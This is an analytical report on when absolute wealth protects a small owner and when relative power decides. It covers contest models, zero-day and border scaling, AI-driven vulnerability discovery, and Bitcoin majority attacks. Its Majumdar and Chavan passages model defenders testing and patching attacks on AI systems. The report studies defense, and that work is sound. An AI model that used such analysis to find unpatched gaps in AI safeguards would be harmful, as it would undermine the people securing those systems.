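# Offense, Defense and the Security of Minority Owners: When Absolute Wealth Protects and When Relative Power Decides

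## What it takes for wealth to protect its owner

A minority owner is a person, firm or state with a small share of the world's wealth or power, however much they own. Such an owner may be safe because they have enough defense in absolute terms, or only as long as they keep up with the strongest rival. The difference matters a lot to owners whose wealth grows more slowly than everyone else's.

Suppose the world holds 100 units of wealth and one owner has 1 of them. This is a consuming owner, who spends most of their returns instead of reinvesting them, so their wealth grows at 2% a year while everyone else's grows at 10%. After 50 years the owner is 2.7 times richer, everyone else is 117 times richer, and the owner's share has dropped from 1% to about 0.02%. Nobody has taken anything from the owner, but the rest of the world could now match everything they have by committing about 0.02% of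 its wealth, down from about 1% at the start. Is the owner as safe as before?

### The offense-defense balance

The usual tool for this question is the offense-defense balance, which is how easy attack is relative to defense. *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (Van Evera 1998) credits the classic treatment to the political scientist Robert Jervis, who wrote in 1978 that offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy another state's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. Jervis also separated two questions that people tend to confuse. The first is whether a state has to spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar the other side spends on forces that could attack. The second is whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to wait.

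The money question matters more for a minority owner. In 1998, Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann expressed it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. A plainer name, which also works where no territory is involved, is the attack-cost ratio, meaning the amount an attacker must spend to succeed for each unit the defender spends. A high ratio favors defense.

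The ratio is usually above 1. Van Evera remarks that conquering is almost never easier than defending, so "offense dominant" in this literature only means that conquest is easier than usual. Small differences in the ratio can still decide wars between near-equals. If attackers need three times the defender's forces, a rival that grows from half the defender's strength to twice it still can't conquer. If they need only one and a half times, the same growth lets the rival conquer. Neither ratio would be enough for the owner in the example to hold out against everyone else at once. That would take a ratio above 99, and above 4,300 after 50 years.

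The balance between offense and defense depends on the kind of conflict, not the era. Jervis recounts that in August 1914 Europe's armies believed whoever moved first on land would gain an insurmountable advantage. They turned out to be wrong. The same countries' navies did not believe this about war at sea, and they prepared to defend, because submarines, mines and coastal fortifications protected a fleet in harbor. Even within one kind of conflict, which side has the advantage can depend on what the defender is trying to do. The experiments in *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) pitted AI agents against each other in contests where each team attacked the other's computers and protected its own. When a successful defense also had to keep the service running, the difference between the attackers' rate of getting in and the defenders' rate of success was not statistically significant.

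The main objection to the idea is that it is hard to measure, and people who think they are measuring it are often measuring something else, which may be skill. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, cites T. N. Dupuy's curves of combat between Allied and German forces in the Second World War, which slightly miss the point where equal forces would have equal success. Dupuy attributed this to better German units. Someone who looked only at force sizes and results might have credited the weapons instead.

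War deaths are another possible measure of the offense-defense balance, but they are a poor measure of how easy conquest is. A quick conquest may kill few people, while the First World War killed millions partly because neither side could break through. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, uses war deaths to argue that technology hardly moves the balance, because deaths per head show almost no long-run trend between 1400 and 2013. Computing also became cheaper by seven orders of magnitude after the 1970s, yet cyberattacks neither disappeared nor became overwhelming. Ben Stewart, commenting on Tabarrok's essay, points to castles, cannon and the machine gun as technologies that did shift the advantage, whatever happened to the death rate. Another commenter, gwern, adds that a graph of past deaths can't show the effect of weapons that people know how to build but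 have had no reason to use.

Tabarrok explains the stability by noting that every attacker also has something to defend, so a technology that makes attack easier makes the attacker more vulnerable too. That may well steady relations between states of similar size, but it is less reassuring for an owner whose rival has thousands of times more resources for defense.

The best reply to the measurement objection is to narrow the claim by specifying the kind of conflict and the objective, treating skill separately, and asking what the attacker would have to spend. Van Evera's two measures provide most of what this requires. One is the chance that a determined aggressor could conquer a target with comparable resources, and the other is the resource advantage an aggressor needs for a given chance of conquest. Skill can go into an "effectiveness coefficient", which Hirshleifer suggests attaching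 to each side's spending. Narrowing the claim makes clear which numbers are needed, but they are still hard to get, especially in cyber operations, where governments keep most of the record secret.

### Whether the attacker can win

Economists describe fights with a contest success function, a formula that gives the expected result of an attack from what each side invests. In the ratio form, which goes back to Gordon Tullock's work on competitions for political favors, a defender who invests D against an attacker who invests A keeps the prize with probability

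D^m / (D^m + A^m)

The exponent m sets how strongly superiority counts. With D = 1 and A = 99, the defender's chance is 1% at m = 1. At m = 2 it is about 0.01%, because the attacker's advantage of 99 to 1 now counts as 9,801 to 1. As m grows without limit, the larger force always wins, as in the Lanchester equations, a standard model of battle. One can also read the result as the share of the prize that the defender keeps. For an owner of divisible wealth, keeping 1% of a fortune for certain is rather different from having a 1% chance of keeping all of it.

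Only the ratio between the two sides' spending matters here. If both spend ten times more, the owner is as secure as before. Growth by itself is therefore harmless, but a fall in the owner's share always makes the owner less secure.

Hirshleifer thought this form gave the wrong answer for many real conflicts. A side that invests nothing loses everything to an opponent who invests anything at all, however little. Peace is therefore impossible: if neither side were armed, either could go from half the prize to the whole of it with one cheap weapon. Yet some countries do live at peace, and some surrender and keep something. Hirshleifer's alternative is the difference form, in which the absolute gap between the two sides decides:

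1 / (1 + exp(k(A − D)))

In the difference form, k plays the same role as m in the ratio form. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, k is 0.04, one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first side puts in about 66 units of effort. The second puts in none and still gets 6.7% of the prize, because winning more would take more effort than the gain is worth. This is reasonable if finding and extracting all the spoils takes a lot of effort even when nobody resists. Hirshleifer expects the difference form to fit conflicts where there are sanctuaries and refuges, information is poor, or the victor gets tired or distracted, and the ratio form to fit an open battlefield with full information. Ewerhart's *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* shows that the difference form can produce peace, submission, insurgency or war, and that advances in weaponry are an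 important cause of conflict but less often end it.

The table applies both forms to the consuming owner, on the assumption that each side commits everything it has and that everyone else attacks together.

| Formula | At the start (1 against 99) | After 50 years (2.7 against 11,622) |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio form, m = 0.5 | 9% | 1.5% |
| Ratio form, m = 1 | 1% | 0.02% |
| Ratio form, m = 2 | 0.01% | about 1 in 19 million |
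| Difference form, k = 0.04 | 1.9% | effectively zero |

The owner would be insecure even without the harsh assumption of a united world. A single rival who started with the same 1 unit and reinvested would be 44 times richer after 50 years, which leaves the owner a chance of about 2% at m = 1.

The difference form is worse than the ratio form for a consuming owner, even though it lets the weak keep something. Hirshleifer does not discuss growth, but if both sides grow tenfold and k stays the same, the ratio is still 99 to 1 while the gap grows from 98 to 980. The owner's chance then falls from 1.9% to almost zero. Matching the rival's growth rate is therefore not enough. The owner has to add as many units as the rival does, which is close to hopeless from a base of 1%.

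Each side's spending on conflict need not be proportional to its wealth. *The Paradox of Power*, by Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, describes how poorer contenders have reason to put a larger share of their wealth into the conflict, and how they often gain on richer ones by doing so. The richer side pulls ahead only when conflict is decisive enough, which in the ratio form means a high m. Committing a larger share probably helps an owner with a third of the rival's wealth, but it can't do much for one with a four-thousandth, because nobody can commit more than everything they own.

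In all these formulas, the attacker can keep buying a better chance by spending more. Some defenses can instead reach saturation, the point at which the defender has covered every route of attack. For example, if a wall has a known number of gaps and the defender has closed all of them, an attacker gains nothing by searching for more. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) works out when a defender who keeps testing and repairing an AI system reaches saturation. Suppose there are N possible attacks, and each open one has at least a probability ε of turning up in any round of testing. Suppose also that repairs work and later updates don't undo them. Then the chance that any attack is still open after t rounds is at most N(1 − ε)^t. With 1,000 attacks and a 10% chance per round, 116 rounds are enough to close all of them with at least 99% probability.

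The attacker's budget appears nowhere in that bound. It does matter in the meantime, when a richer attacker may find an open gap before the defender does. It also goes on mattering if the set of possible attacks keeps growing, as it does when an AI system accepts longer inputs or gains new tools. Majumdar and Chavan show that in the growing case defenders eventually close each particular attack, and yet at every moment some other attack may be open. So saturation needs a finite list, or at least a list that grows more slowly than the repairs. (Whether more spending on both sides brings it closer is the subject of OD-scaling, the pattern in which rising investment favors offense first and defense later.)

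### Whether winning pays

An attacker who can win may still have no reason to try. Take an owner worth 100 who spends 10 on defense. If the attack-cost ratio is above 10, a successful attack costs more than 100 and can't bring in more than 100, so a profit-seeking attacker stays away. If the seizure destroys half the wealth, or the owner manages to hide half, the attacker gets only 50 and a ratio above 5 is enough. In general the owner is safe from profit-seekers when the attack-cost ratio exceeds

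s × W / D

where W is the owner's wealth, D is what they spend on defense and s is the fraction of the wealth that survives the seizure.

The attacker's own wealth does not affect this test, because someone with a million units loses just as much on a bad robbery as someone with a thousand. The consuming owner does fairly well by this test. If they always put a tenth of their wealth into defense, the ratio they need is 10 at the start and still 10 after 50 years, even though their share has shrunk by a factor of more than 40.

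Majumdar and Chavan reach a similar result by modeling the attacker's choice. The attacker and the defender race to find the same flaw, and if the attacker finds it first, the attacker profits until the defender repairs it. The first unit of searching earns the attacker's gain per day of access times the productivity of the search, divided by the product of the defender's discovery rate and repair rate. Each further unit earns less than the one before, so if the first earns no more than it costs, the attacker does best not to search at all. Again, the attacker's total wealth does not affect the result. Deterrence may still not be worth its cost to the defender. When discovery is expensive compared with the expected loss, the defender does better to accept some break-ins. Among states, *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* finds that the arms needed to deter attack are cheap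 when the defensive advantage is high.

This protection depends on the attacker wanting profit, and many don't. Van Evera describes states that expand because their borders are hard to defend. They want strong points, strategic depth, sources of raw materials and the removal of hostile neighbors. For such an attacker, the owner's wealth may be a small part of the prize, and the attacker's own wealth matters again because it determines whether they can afford the attack. If the owner has a tenth of their wealth in defense and the attack-cost ratio is 10, a successful attack costs everyone else about 1% of their wealth at the start and about 0.02% after 50 years. A profit-seeker doesn't care about that change, since the attack only breaks even in both years. An attacker who wants a harbor or a buffer zone might care very much. An owner with 0.02% of the world's wealth doesn't threaten anyone's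 rank, which removes one reason to attack them, but an attacker could still want their harbor.

The protection can also fail because technology makes attack cheaper. If the attack-cost ratio drops from 20 to 4, the owner worth 100 must raise defense spending from 10 to more than 25 to keep robbery unprofitable. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that AI may shift the balance between attack and defense, sometimes unpredictably, because a tool that finds software flaws for defenders may also find them for attackers. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, if an attacker's search costs halve, the defender must double the product of discovery and repair rates to deter the attack.

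The ratio may also change as the defender spends more. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models the use of AI on both sides of cybersecurity, where attackers can gain from stronger attacks and from damaging the defenses themselves. The gain from damaging defenses is zero when the defender has deployed nothing and grows in proportion to what they deploy, so a defender who begins with the advantage can lose it by investing more. If that is right, doubling the defense budget may less than double the attacker's costs, and multiplying the budget by the ratio overstates those costs when the budget is large.

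These models treat the cost of attack as fixed, but research can lower it, and the richest actors can fund the most research. They can also use the resulting methods on many owners, which spreads the development cost over many attacks. An attacker's wealth can therefore make it cheap to rob a particular owner, even if it plays no part in the decision to do so.

### Four sources of protection

An owner who can't outfight the strongest rival can still be protected in four ways. The first is saturation, which makes the rival's wealth irrelevant once it is reached. The second is that an attack may cost more than it yields, in which case relative wealth matters only through the attacker's motives and through technology. The other two are retaliation and third-party protection.

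Retaliation can harm an attacker even after it has won. A retaliatory force has to survive the attack and reach something the attacker values, but it doesn't have to hold territory or win a war. The threat also works on attackers who want rank or security, since they too have things to lose. But a rich rival may be able to find and destroy the force before it can be used. Van Evera notes that where conquest is easy, aggressors have less to fear from reprisals, because their victories are more decisive and leave the victim less able to strike back. So an owner who relies on retaliation needs a force that can still strike after the war is lost.

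Third-party protection is security that someone else supplies, such as a state protecting its citizens and firms, or an ally or coalition protecting a small state. Van Evera counts defensive alliances, and outside powers that step in against an aggressor, as part of the offense-defense balance. This report treats them separately because the owner doesn't control them. The owner's security then depends on the protector's relative power and its willingness to use it. A protector may also need offensive forces to reach its ally, and those forces alarm other states. France had this problem after the First World War, when it was committed to allies in Eastern Europe but could help them only by attacking Germany. According to Jervis, France did not intend to keep the commitment once Germany became strong.

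## Garfinkel and Dafoe's model: when more spending favors the defender

In the ratio form of the contest success function, an attack's chance of success does not change when both sides double their spending. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) conclude in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that many real conflicts probably don't behave this way. In their models of invasion and of software security, rising investment on both sides first helps the attacker and later the defender. They call this pattern OD-scaling, for "offensive-then-defensive".

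The balance between offense and defense can depend on how much both sides spend, as well as on the ratio between their spending. In 1995 the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones defined the balance as the investment ratio an attacker needs for victory, so if $3 million of offense just beats $1 million of defense, the balance is 3:1. This implies that $6 million just beats $2 million, which may not hold if the defender is building a wall along a border. Half a wall is worth little because the attacker can go around it, so doubling the money to close the border far more than doubles the wall's value. France did not extend the Maginot Line, its chain of fortifications in the east, along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and the German plan of 1940 depended on that gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done better if both countries had invested twice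 as much.

### Software flaws

The software model is about zero-days, which are flaws that an attacker knows of and the software's maker does not. A program has N flaws. The attacker puts in effort A and the defender effort D, measured so that one unit of effort finds one flaw, and each side's finds are a random selection from the N. The attacker finds min(N, A) flaws, and the chance that the defender has missed any one of them is (N − min(N, D))/N. The expected number of zero-days is therefore

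min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The table applies this to a program with 100 flaws. Its last column is the attack-cost ratio for an attacker who wants one zero-day.

| Defender's effort | Zero-days for an attacker with equal effort | Zero-days for an attacker with unlimited effort | Attacker's effort per unit of defense, for one zero-day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 | 0.04 |
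| 90 | 9 | 10 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | impossible |

When both sides examine only a little of the program, they rarely find the same flaws, so most of what the attacker finds is usable. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that this is why defenders gain little from hunting for flaws. The model supports this argument at low effort, where a defender who finds ten flaws makes only a tenth of the attacker's finds unusable. As both sides search more, their finds overlap more. Once the defender has found all 100 flaws, the attacker has none to use, however large A is. Before that point, even a very rich attacker can't find more usable flaws than the defender has missed.

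### Borders

In the invasion model, the attacker can strike at any of N points along a front, and the defender doesn't know which. No more than M troops can usefully fight at one point, and the attacker needs B times the defender's force there to break through. The defender does best to spread out evenly. The attacker does best to pack as many points as possible with M troops each, starting with one and moving on to the next when it is full. If aᵢ is the attacking force at point i, the total that gets through is

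the sum over all points of max(0, aᵢ − B × min(M, D/N))

In an example with ten points, a maximum of 1 unit of force at each, and a required ratio of 2, each unit of defense stops 2 units of attack. If both sides have 1 unit, the defender has 0.1 at each point. The attacker sends its whole unit to one point, loses 0.2 and gets 0.8 through. With 2 units each, the defender has 0.2 at each point, and the attacker gets 0.6 through at each of two points, or 1.2 in total. With 5 units each, the defender has 0.5 at every point, just enough to stop the maximum of 1 unit, so the defense holds against an attacker of any size.

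Before Garfinkel and Dafoe, the British military writer Liddell Hart argued that an army needs a certain number of troops for each stretch of front, and that with fewer, it leaves gaps an attacker can break through. A much more detailed model by Stephen Biddle and colleagues, with several dozen parameters, also produces OD-scaling. There is less evidence from actual battles. Garfinkel and Dafoe describe the Normandy landings of 1944, where Allied deception made Germany spread its forces over many possible landing sites. The Allies were already short of room on one beach, so they could not have used much larger forces there, while much larger German forces could have covered every site. This fits the model, but no one can test what would have happened with larger armies.

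### Missiles and the four conditions

Garfinkel and Dafoe identify four conditions that together produce OD-scaling, though it can arise without all of them. Local defense superiority means a defender who fully covers one route of attack stops nearly everything on that route. Saturation means the defender can fully cover every route with enough investment. Gap exploitation means that with less investment, the attacker will probably find some route where the defender's coverage is much thinner. Aggregative success means an attack achieves something if, and only if, it succeeds on at least one route. The attacker can therefore exploit gaps at moderate levels of investment, until full coverage removes them at high levels.

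Missile defense probably lacks saturation. Suppose an attacker fires A missiles at a ship, and the defender divides D interceptors evenly among them. Each interceptor destroys its missile with probability P, and a missile that gets past them hits with probability Q. The expected number of hits is

Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

If Q is 1 and P is 0.9, ten interceptors against ten missiles let one through. A hundred against a hundred let ten through, so the damage grows in proportion when both sides grow equally. To hold the damage to one hit, the defender needs one interceptor per missile against 10 missiles, two per missile against 100 and three per missile against 1,000. No fixed stock of interceptors is enough, because an attacker can always fire more missiles than that.

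A defender with an unlimited supply could in principle surround the ship with a solid wall of interceptors. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt this would work, since the interceptors would get in each other's way and destroy one another. They consider saturation more plausible, though far from certain, for swarms of defensive drones, which could hover, coordinate and deal with several attackers in turn. The formula also compares numbers of missiles rather than their cost, so a defender with very cheap interceptors might still afford to keep up.

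### What this means for a minority owner

Garfinkel and Dafoe do not discuss owners whose share of wealth is falling, but these models imply a rule for them. If a defender can saturate the attack surface, the cost of safety depends on the size of that surface, and an owner who can pay it is safe however small their share of the world's wealth. Otherwise, the cost depends on what the attacker spends, and the owner has to keep pace with that spending.

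Suppose the consuming owner spends all their wealth on defending the ten-point border. Their force starts at 1 unit and grows 2% a year, while a rival's starts at 1 unit and grows 10% a year. At the start, 0.8 of the rival's units get through. After 50 years the owner has 2.7 units, the rival has 117 and can fill every point, and 4.6 units get through. But after 81 years the owner has 5 units, and nothing gets through. Absolute growth eventually makes this owner safe, though falling behind makes things worse for decades first. Against missiles, the same owner never becomes safe. After 50 years they would need more than 230 interceptors to limit 117 missiles to a single hit.

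A small owner can have a lot to defend relative to its size. A country with a hundredth of its neighbor's area and the same shape has a tenth of the border, so it has ten times as much border to defend per square mile. A small firm that runs the same operating system as a large one is exposed to the same flaws. This disadvantage may be avoidable. In *The Adversarial Discount*, having many systems to protect stops being a handicap if the defender can fully combine the warning signs from all of them.

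The border result also depends on the attacker striking only once. Garfinkel and Dafoe acknowledge that their models cover a single round, with no reinforcements or later waves. They expect the basic pattern to hold over more rounds but have not explored this in depth. Further rounds could matter a great deal to an owner facing a much richer rival. In the invasion model the two sides wear each other down, so when 10 attacking units meet 5 defending ones, both forces are destroyed. A rival with 20 units could then send the other 10 across an undefended border. If the owner can't replace losses as fast as the rival, relative spending decides the outcome again. Software is different because an attack doesn't use up a patch.

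Layered defenses are an intermediate case between the border and the missiles. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, considers what happens if AI lets attackers make huge numbers of truly different attempts. With n defenses that each fail with probability p, one attempt gets through with probability p^n, and the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p^n)^N. With ten defenses that each fail 43% of the time, the chance that any of five attempts succeeds is 0.1%. Keeping the chance that low against five million attempts takes about 27 defenses. More attempts do help the attacker, but a modest number of extra defenses offsets an enormous increase in attempts.

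This works only if the defenses fail independently. If one stolen password gets an attacker past five of them, those five amount to one defense. Better attacks are also much harder to offset than more attacks. By the same formula, if the attacker's AI raises each defense's failure rate from 43% to 60%, five attempts against ten defenses succeed 3% of the time, almost 30 times as often as before. And if a defense stays beaten once attackers learn how to beat it, the defender has to catch them while they are still trying. In Lohn's example, each of 15 defenses takes about 20 attempts to break, and the defender has a 5% chance of noticing each attempt and then repairs everything. The chance that any of 100,000 attackers gets through is just under 5%.

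### When new flaws keep arriving

The software model has a fixed list of flaws, but programmers keep adding new ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe say that the long run clearly favors defense only if defenders can find most flaws and do so faster than new ones appear. Majumdar and Chavan also prove that closing a fixed list of N attacks on an AI system takes at most N/ε rounds of testing on average, where ε is again the lowest chance that an open attack turns up in a round. This bound is very loose. For 1,000 attacks and a 10% chance per round, it gives 10,000 rounds, while a tighter bound in the same proof gives about 76.

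Repairs that close a whole family of attacks help much more. Suppose each round tests one of 1,000 attacks at random. If each repair closes only the attack tested, closing all 1,000 takes about 7,500 rounds on average. If the attacks fall into ten equal families and each repair closes a family, it takes about 29 rounds.

Some attack may always remain open if the attack surface grows forever, but Majumdar and Chavan prove that defenders close all the attacks possible at any given input length in finite time. The work can continue forever only because longer inputs are allowed. An owner could therefore reach saturation by refusing to extend a system, provided that testing can still find every attack and updates don't undo old repairs, but would have to do without new features.

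Most owners will keep adding software, so speed matters as well as coverage. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models open flaws as a queue, which a flaw leaves when defenders patch it or attackers exploit it. In one example, 5 flaws arrive per unit of time and attackers exploit 2.06 of them. If AI makes arrivals, attacks and patching all four times faster, the backlog stays the same but attackers exploit 8.24 flaws per unit of time. That is still 41% of flaws, but the owner has four times as many break-ins to deal with. If patching doesn't speed up but arrivals and attacks do, attackers exploit 13.23 flaws per unit of time.

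Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, reach a bleaker result by assuming that attackers who work on a flaw attract others. In their baseline, the number of attackers grows at a rate of 0.15, defenders discover flaws at a rate of 0.25, and they patch them at a rate of 0.20 after allowing for the queue. Each flaw then leads to 34 exploits on average. When AI doubles the capabilities of both sides, attacker growth rises to 0.55, discovery to 0.50 and patching to 1.20, so attackers multiply faster than defenders discover flaws. Most flaws still lead to a limited number of exploits, but the rare ones that stay hidden for a long time attract so many attackers that the average becomes infinite.

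With these numbers, any equal improvement beyond about 1.7 times has the same effect, and further improvement never lets the defender recover, which is the opposite of OD-scaling. This result depends on the questionable assumption that AI doubles the rate at which attackers arrive but not the rate at which they finish and leave, so their net growth more than triples. Cosandal and colleagues also model attackers who lose interest over time, and in that version the average stays finite. Their advice that a defender with a fixed budget should balance discovery against patching holds in both versions, because speeding up the faster one does little if the other can't keep up.

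### Who finds the same flaws, and who fixes them

The software model also assumes that attackers and defenders find flaws independently. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect automated tools to make their finds more similar, and show that this would favor the defender. Linux shows signs of this. The kernel maintainer greg k-h (2026) reported that different groups were sending in the same flaw within the few days it takes to merge a fix. But the overlap is only partial. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested ten AI models on 95 known flaws. The best single model found 65 in four passes, while all the models together found 84 when given context. A defender who relied on the best model alone would have left 19 flaws to an attacker who ran everything. Even the same model varies between runs, with one pass finding on average 68% of what four passes find.

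More overlap would help a defender less against a much richer attacker than against one with similar effort. Suppose both sides search the 100 flaws in the same order. A defender with an effort of 10 then leaves an equal attacker no zero-days, instead of the 9 it would leave if the finds were independent. But an attacker with an effort of 90 still gets 80, instead of 81. Attackers can also avoid overlap on purpose. According to *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a 2026 essay, they concentrate on code that defenders are known not to have tested with fuzzing, an older method that feeds a program large numbers of automatically generated inputs.

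The same essay argues that AI is moving the search for flaws from sparse to dense coverage. It estimates that Anthropic's AI model Mythos Preview, together with earlier tools, found 70–80% of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed. If that is right, defenders of that code are past the worst point in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model but some way from saturation. If they have found 75 of 100 flaws, an attacker with equal effort would still get about 19 zero-days, twice as many as when both sides spent 10.

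In the software model, "the defender" is everyone with an interest in patching, including the software's maker, outside researchers and other users. This greatly helps a minority owner who uses the same software as everyone else, because richer users pay for most of the search for vulnerabilities. An owner with custom software has to pay for all of it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds the condition that companies have to invest in defense.

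Owners also have to install the patches. In the model, a flaw no longer counts once the defender knows of it, but attackers can learn from a published patch where the flaw was, which makes anyone who hasn't installed the patch easier to attack. According to *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, software makers and researchers published about 48,000 flaws in 2025, and organizations commonly have tens of thousands of flaws waiting to be fixed and take weeks to fix one. Some older devices can't accept updates. So the makers of a program could reach saturation while many of its users remain exposed.

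### The cheapest way to deter an attacker

An owner who can't reach saturation may still be able to make searching unprofitable for the attacker. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, this requires the product of the owner's discovery and repair rates to reach a threshold, which rises in proportion to the productivity of the attacker's searching. Since only the product matters, the owner can choose the cheapest combination of the two rates. That means spending the same total on discovery and repair, counting the value of existing capability, unless the owner already has more than enough of one.

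In one of their examples, a unit of discovery costs 0.6 and a unit of repair costs 1.2. The defender already has 1 unit of each and needs the product of the two to reach 6.67. The cheapest solution is to raise discovery to 3.65 and repair to 1.83, which costs 2.58. Improving only discovery would cost 3.40.

The total cost of the two rates grows with the square root of the required product. If attackers' searches become 100 times more productive and the defender's own prices stay the same, deterrence costs ten times as much. Majumdar and Chavan do not discuss progress on both sides, but their formula implies that deterrence would cost a tenth of what it did before if discovery and repair also became 100 times cheaper, and the same as before if only discovery did while repair stayed slow and expensive.

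## Encryption keys and Bitcoin mining: protection by length and protection by share

Bitcoin, a digital currency with no central bank or company behind it, relies on both absolute and relative strength. A secret number, the private key, controls each holding, and an owner can make a key strong enough regardless of anyone else's wealth. The public ledger that records payments is safe only while honest participants have more computing power than an attacker.

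### A longer key

Someone trying to guess a key has to test half of all possible keys on average, and each added bit doubles the number of possible keys. An attacker who could test a billion billion keys a second would take about 5 trillion years to find a 128-bit key. With a million times more computing power, it would take 5 million years, but 20 more bits would bring that back to 5 trillion, because 2^20 is about a million. The owner would have to store a slightly longer number and do a little more computation. In the opening example, everyone else became 117 times richer in 50 years, and seven more bits would be enough to offset that increase.

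Each extra bit in the key doubles the attack-cost ratio, so the owner can make it as high as they need. This is not strictly saturation, because every extra guess slightly improves the attacker's chances. A small holder is as safe as a large one with the same kind of key, and slightly safer from attackers seeking profit, because the attack costs the same but yields less.

Most keys on the internet need more than one extra bit to double the attacker's work, because there are better attacks than guessing. Bitcoin's keys use elliptic-curve mathematics, and the best published general attack on a 256-bit key of this kind takes about 2^128 steps. RSA, an older system, relies on the difficulty of factoring a large number into two primes. Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, rates an 862-bit RSA key as about as strong as a 74-bit key that an attacker can only guess. By the usual formula for the best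 known factoring method, going from 2,048 to 3,072 bits multiplies the attacker's work by about four million. Canceling a millionfold increase in computing power therefore takes roughly 1,000 more bits of RSA, compared with 20 for a key that can only be guessed, but the extra bits still add little work for the key's owner.

### A larger share

A key proves that the owner approved a payment, but a dishonest owner could approve two payments with the same coins. Bitcoin relies on miners to settle which one counts. They collect payments into blocks and race to solve a puzzle that takes a lot of computation. The winner adds the next block to the ledger and earns a reward. If two versions of the ledger exist, the one with more computation behind it counts. In the *Bitcoin paper* of 2008, the pseudonymous inventor Satoshi Nakamoto called this "essentially one-CPU-one-vote".

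An attacker who wants to take back a payment has to build a version without it that overtakes the honest one. If the attacker has a share q of all the computing power, and q is below one half, the chance of ever catching up from z blocks behind is

(q/(1 − q))^z

An attacker with half or more of the mining power is certain to catch up eventually. The last column of the table is less reassuring than the formula alone because it allows for an attacker who starts mining in secret when the payment is made and may already have several blocks by the time the recipient has waited for six.

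| Attacker's share of computing power | Chance of catching up from six blocks behind | Chance of reversing a payment after the recipient waits six blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0002% | 0.06% |
| 30% | 0.6% | 16% |
| 45% | 30% | 73% |
| 50% or more | certain | certain |

In Bitcoin mining, only shares of total computing power matter, as in the ratio form of the contest success function. If an attacker with a 10% share increases its computing power tenfold while everyone else's stays the same, its share rises to 53%.

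Protection by share in Bitcoin depends on the honest miners' share of mining power, not on the owner's share of coins. Honest miners protect someone with a tiny holding as well as they protect a billionaire, but this is third-party protection, and the owner can do little if those miners lose their majority. An attacker with a majority could reverse their own recent payments and keep other people's payments out of the ledger, but still couldn't spend other people's coins without the owners' keys.

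### The price of an honest majority

In *Trust at Scale* (2024), the economist Eric Budish argues that this kind of security is very expensive. He reasons that miners keep joining until they spend about as much on each block as they earn from it, so a payment of p per block buys p worth of computation. An attack costs some multiple a of that amount. A successful attack that yields V is unprofitable only if a × p is greater than V, so p must be greater than V/a. The system has to pay p for every block for as long as it runs, even to prevent a single theft.

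Suppose an attack costs as much as ten blocks of mining. To deter a theft of $1 million, the system has to pay miners more than $100,000 per block, or about $5 billion a year at Bitcoin's rate of one block every ten minutes. *The Economic Limits of Bitcoin and Anonymous, Decentralized Trust on the Blockchain* points out that deterring a theft of $1 billion costs 1,000 times as much. In this example, that is about $5 trillion a year. With encryption keys, the owner can offset the same thousandfold increase in the attacker's budget by making the key ten bits longer.

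Yet nobody has carried out a successful majority attack on Bitcoin. *The Economic Limits of Bitcoin and the Blockchain* (Budish, 2019) explains that miners use specialized machines with no other use, and that an attack would destroy confidence in the currency, so the attacker would lose the value of the machines as well as the cost of running them. This explanation works for attackers who want money, but a government that wanted to destroy Bitcoin would welcome the collapse. It also depends on the market for machines, because an attacker could cheaply use equipment that miners had mothballed, as the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago describes. An attack could also become worthwhile if Bitcoin grew much more useful while the rewards to miners did not keep up.

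Recipients of large payments can wait for more blocks, which raises a but slows down trade. They can also turn to the law, though Budish limits the argument to systems without legal support. An exchange that knows its customers' identities can sue a thief. Andolfatto (2019), in comments on *The Economic Limits of Bitcoin and the Blockchain*, notes that large societies have historically delegated their record-keeping. Delegation is probably cheaper than mining, but it requires a trustworthy institution, which Bitcoin's inventor wanted to do without.

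Majority attacks have succeeded against smaller networks. *The Economic Limits of Bitcoin and the Blockchain* (Budish, 2018) mentions an $18 million attack on Bitcoin Gold, which took place a few weeks after the first public draft of the argument. Ethereum Classic suffered three attacks between July 31 and August 29, 2020. Its miners used graphics cards that could also mine Ethereum, a far larger network, so a small part of Ethereum's mining equipment was enough for a majority, and anyone could rent such equipment by the hour. The blockchain analysis firm Bitquery estimated that the first attacker spent about $200,000 on rented computing power and reversed payments worth about $5.6 million. Doubling Ethereum Classic's computing power would not have made it safer if the computing power available to rent had also doubled.

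A more recent case is Monero, a currency designed for mining on ordinary processors, which makes it easy for miners to come and go. In August and September 2025, a project called Qubic, which paid miners with its own token, gathered enough of Monero's computing power to replace six blocks once and 18 blocks another time. Qubic claimed to have a majority of the computing power, but outside analysts disputed this. It may not have needed a majority to replace six blocks, because a miner with a 35% share has a 2.4% chance of catching up from six blocks behind and can keep trying.

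### Getting around the key

Thieves rarely guess keys, because it is easier to steal them or deceive their holders. In February 2025 North Korean hackers took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit by getting its staff to approve a transfer that looked routine. A month earlier, kidnappers in France had seized David Balland, a co-founder of Ledger, which makes devices for storing keys. They cut off one of his fingers and demanded a ransom in cryptocurrency before the police freed him. Longer keys would have made no difference in either case. Keys also protect only the control of records, so even an unbreakable ledger that shows who owns a field can't keep an army out of it.

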